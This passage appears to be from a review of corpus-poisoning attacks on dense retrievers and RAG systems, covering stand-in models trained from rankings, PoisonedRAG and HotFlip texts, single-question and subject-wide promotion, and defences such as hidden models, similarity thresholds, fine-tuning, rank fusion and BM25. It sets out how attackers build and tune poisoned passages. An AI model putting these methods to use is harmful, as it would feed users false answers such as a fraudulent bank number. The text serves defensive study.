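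Weak transfer should be less of a problem for attacks that use relevant text. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a stand-in model using only the top ten results that a system returned. Their attack joins the document it promotes to a genuine document on the query's subject, then replaces some words with synonyms that raise the similarity under the stand-in. On MS MARCO's document collection, 35.2% of the promoted documents reached the top ten, compared with 38.8% when the researchers optimised directly on the target model and 15.8% when they joined the documents without replacing any words. The stand-in therefore gave the attacker about 84% of the improvement over joining alone that full access would have given.

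This is the strongest evidence that an attacker can build a useful stand-in for a retriever from rankings alone. However, it comes from a single target model, and both the target and the stand-in were BERT-type models. Wei and colleagues also did not run the attack with an off-the-shelf encoder in place of the trained stand-in, so it is unclear how much training it to imitate the target contributed.

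*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* found transfer rates below 1%, but it tested only direct transfer. Its results do not cover attacks through a trained copy of the target, which it calls "an important open threat model". The study left these attacks out partly because larger models are harder to copy, and training faithful copies of several large retrievers would have taken substantial resources. A poor copy would also have made the targets look safer than they are.

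Xi and colleagues say that attacks through an open stand-in model become much weaker when that model differs from the target's retriever. This is plausible, but their results support it only weakly. They tested PoisonedRAG texts that copy the question, and versions optimised on Contriever with HotFlip, against one system that used Contriever and another that used the two combined encoders. The table shows how often, in per cent, each system gave the attacker's answer with one inserted text per question, averaged over three collections and four language models.

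| Attack | Contriever | Qwen3 0.6B and BGE-M3 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Question copied into the text | 37 | 36 |
| HotFlip text optimised on Contriever | 33 | 30 |
| Text from a model trained on the system's answers | 73 | 74 |

The HotFlip texts did worse than the copied questions even against Contriever, where the stand-in and the target were the same model. Their success fell by three points on the other system, compared with one point for the copied questions, so most of the shortfall has a cause other than weak transfer. Xi and colleagues suggest that the errors HotFlip introduces make a text less credible, which would affect the final answer even if the text ranked highly. The drop may be small partly because these HotFlip texts started from the question and probably kept some of its words.

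### One question or every question

How much weak transfer protects a system depends on what the attacker wants. To disrupt all searches, an attacker needs passages that rank highly for queries with little in common. No text is relevant to all of those queries, so the passages' high ranking depends on the quirks of one encoder. Such passages rarely transfer to other encoders, and they are hard to build even with full access to the model.

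An attacker targeting one question can write a passage about it or paste the question into the passage, without using any model. The passage only has to outscore the genuine passages for that query. The attacker can also ask the question, check whether the passage appears, and revise it if it does not.

Many realistic aims are this narrow. A fraudster might only want people who search for a bank's telephone number to find a false one. Commercial promotion is slightly broader, since customers ask about a product in many ways. Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated this with an invented phone brand. They added ten adversarial passages to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting rival phones, and used E5 as the retriever. The invented brand appeared in the top ten for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone, compared with 75% for the iPhone. Ten copies of the same advertisement without optimised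 text never appeared.

The passages were built with full access to E5, so the result does not show that the attack would work on a hidden model. An attacker who targets a whole subject cannot copy every question into a passage, so depends more on optimisation than one who targets a single question. So far, passages that target a whole subject have transferred mainly between related models.

### Secrecy, private fine-tuning and changing models

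Keeping the model's name secret takes almost no effort and forces an attacker to guess or investigate, but the attacker can still identify the model from search results. Raelijohn and colleagues tried to make this harder by discarding results below a minimum cosine similarity. With three results per question, a threshold of 0.60 reduced the number of questions that identified the model from 1,249 to 194, and a threshold of 0.75 reduced it to 8.

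How many relevant passages a threshold removes depends on the encoder. At a threshold of 0.60, the share of relevant passages among the first 1,000 results fell from 97% to 82% for MiniLM and from 54% to 2% for LaBSE, a multilingual encoder. For E5-large, the share did not change even at 0.75 because nearly all of its results scored above the threshold, so the threshold would do little to disguise E5-large. An operator can also hide the retrieved documents completely, but then users cannot check where an answer came from.

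*Semantic Chameleon* recommends non-standard embedding models as a defense. Its evidence is a small test on a security vendor's documentation, which changed the document collection as well as the model, so the model alone may not explain the result. An unusual model would stop an attacker who relies on a list of popular ones. It would do little against texts that are relevant to the query, or against an attacker who can train a copy of the model.

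An attacker cannot find a privately fine-tuned model on a list of public models or buy access to it. After heavy fine-tuning, Contriever-ms resisted broad adversarial passages built on its parent model better than it resisted narrower ones, but nobody has measured how much protection light fine-tuning on a company's own documents gives. The operator also needs suitable training data and has to re-encode the collection with each new version of the model.

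Fine-tuning also does not prevent imitation. Wei and colleagues' target was a fine-tuned version of a public model, and attacking through their stand-in worked almost as well as having full access to the target, even though the stand-in started from plain BERT. An attacker who knew which public model the target was based on could start from that model instead, which might produce a closer copy.

Replacing the embedding model should disable most broad passages built for the old one, unless the new model is closely related to it. The operator must then re-encode every document, because the new model's query vectors can't be compared with the old model's passage vectors. The fees can be modest; Tamber and colleagues estimated that encoding about 8.7 million MS MARCO passages and queries with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large cost $88. Encoding a large company's files could cost far more, and the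 operator would also have to check that the new model retrieves well.

The matrices that Maystre and colleagues learned can convert a new model's query vectors into the old model's coordinates, so an operator who switches models could keep the old index. That would undo much of the benefit of switching, because the index would still contain the adversarial passages' old vectors. If the converted queries land near the old query vectors, as they must for ordinary retrieval to work, the adversarial passages will probably still rank highly.

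Changing the model also does not protect against passages that an attacker inserts afterwards. How often an operator would have to switch depends on how quickly attackers identify the new model and adapt to it, which nobody has measured.

### Requiring two retrievers to agree

An operator can exploit weak transfer by running two unrelated encoders and showing a passage only if it ranks in the top 20 under both. This rule would have blocked nearly all the broad passages in Li and colleagues' transfer tests. It requires two indexes and encoding every query twice. It would also remove genuine passages that only one encoder ranks in its top 20, possibly many of them, because even models with similar embedding spaces often share few top results.

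A less strict method, reciprocal rank fusion, adds up scores based on a passage's rank under each encoder:

score(p) = 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the passage's ranks, and 60 is the usual constant. A list that does not contain the passage adds nothing to its score, so an adversarial passage that ranks first under one encoder and is missing from the other's list scores 1/61. A genuine passage with rank r under both encoders scores 2/(60 + r), which is higher whenever r is below 62. Every genuine passage in the top 61 of both lists therefore outranks the adversarial one. If there are at least ten such passages, the adversarial passage cannot reach the top ten.

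Fusion gives much less protection against relevant text. Xi and colleagues' combined system used fusion, yet copied questions had a success rate only one point lower than on the system with Contriever alone. That comparison measured final answers and also changed the encoders, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fusion. An attacker could also optimise a passage against both encoders, or against several others in the hope that it works on both. None of these studies tested the strict rule or measured how many genuine results it would remove.

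Adding BM25 applies the same idea, with word matching in place of the second encoder. Many systems already do this because it improves ordinary search. *Semantic Chameleon* tested it with 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. Each attack inserted two documents and counted as retrieved only if both reached the top five. With vector search alone, 38% of the attacks were retrieved. None were retrieved when BM25 contributed 30%, 50% or 70% of the score.

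However, the defence did not work on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, where documents optimised only for vector similarity were retrieved every time, with or without BM25. *Semantic Chameleon* still counts these attacks as failures, because the documents also appeared for many harmless queries and an operator might notice them. That criterion is reasonable for a hidden attack, but the documents did reach the search results.

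Attackers can also adapt by optimising documents for both vector similarity and shared words. When *Semantic Chameleon* tested this, all 25 attacks were retrieved under all three weightings. Between 20% and 44% also stayed out of the results for most harmless queries, and the share was highest when BM25 had the most weight. These tests used only 2,000 documents from the security collection, so the rates are not comparable with the 38% on the full collection. *Semantic Chameleon* did not measure how the weightings affect ordinary search quality.

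BM25 also gives higher scores to passages containing the words that an attacker targeting a single question would include anyway, which helps explain why Hu and colleagues' texts did so well on a hybrid search engine.
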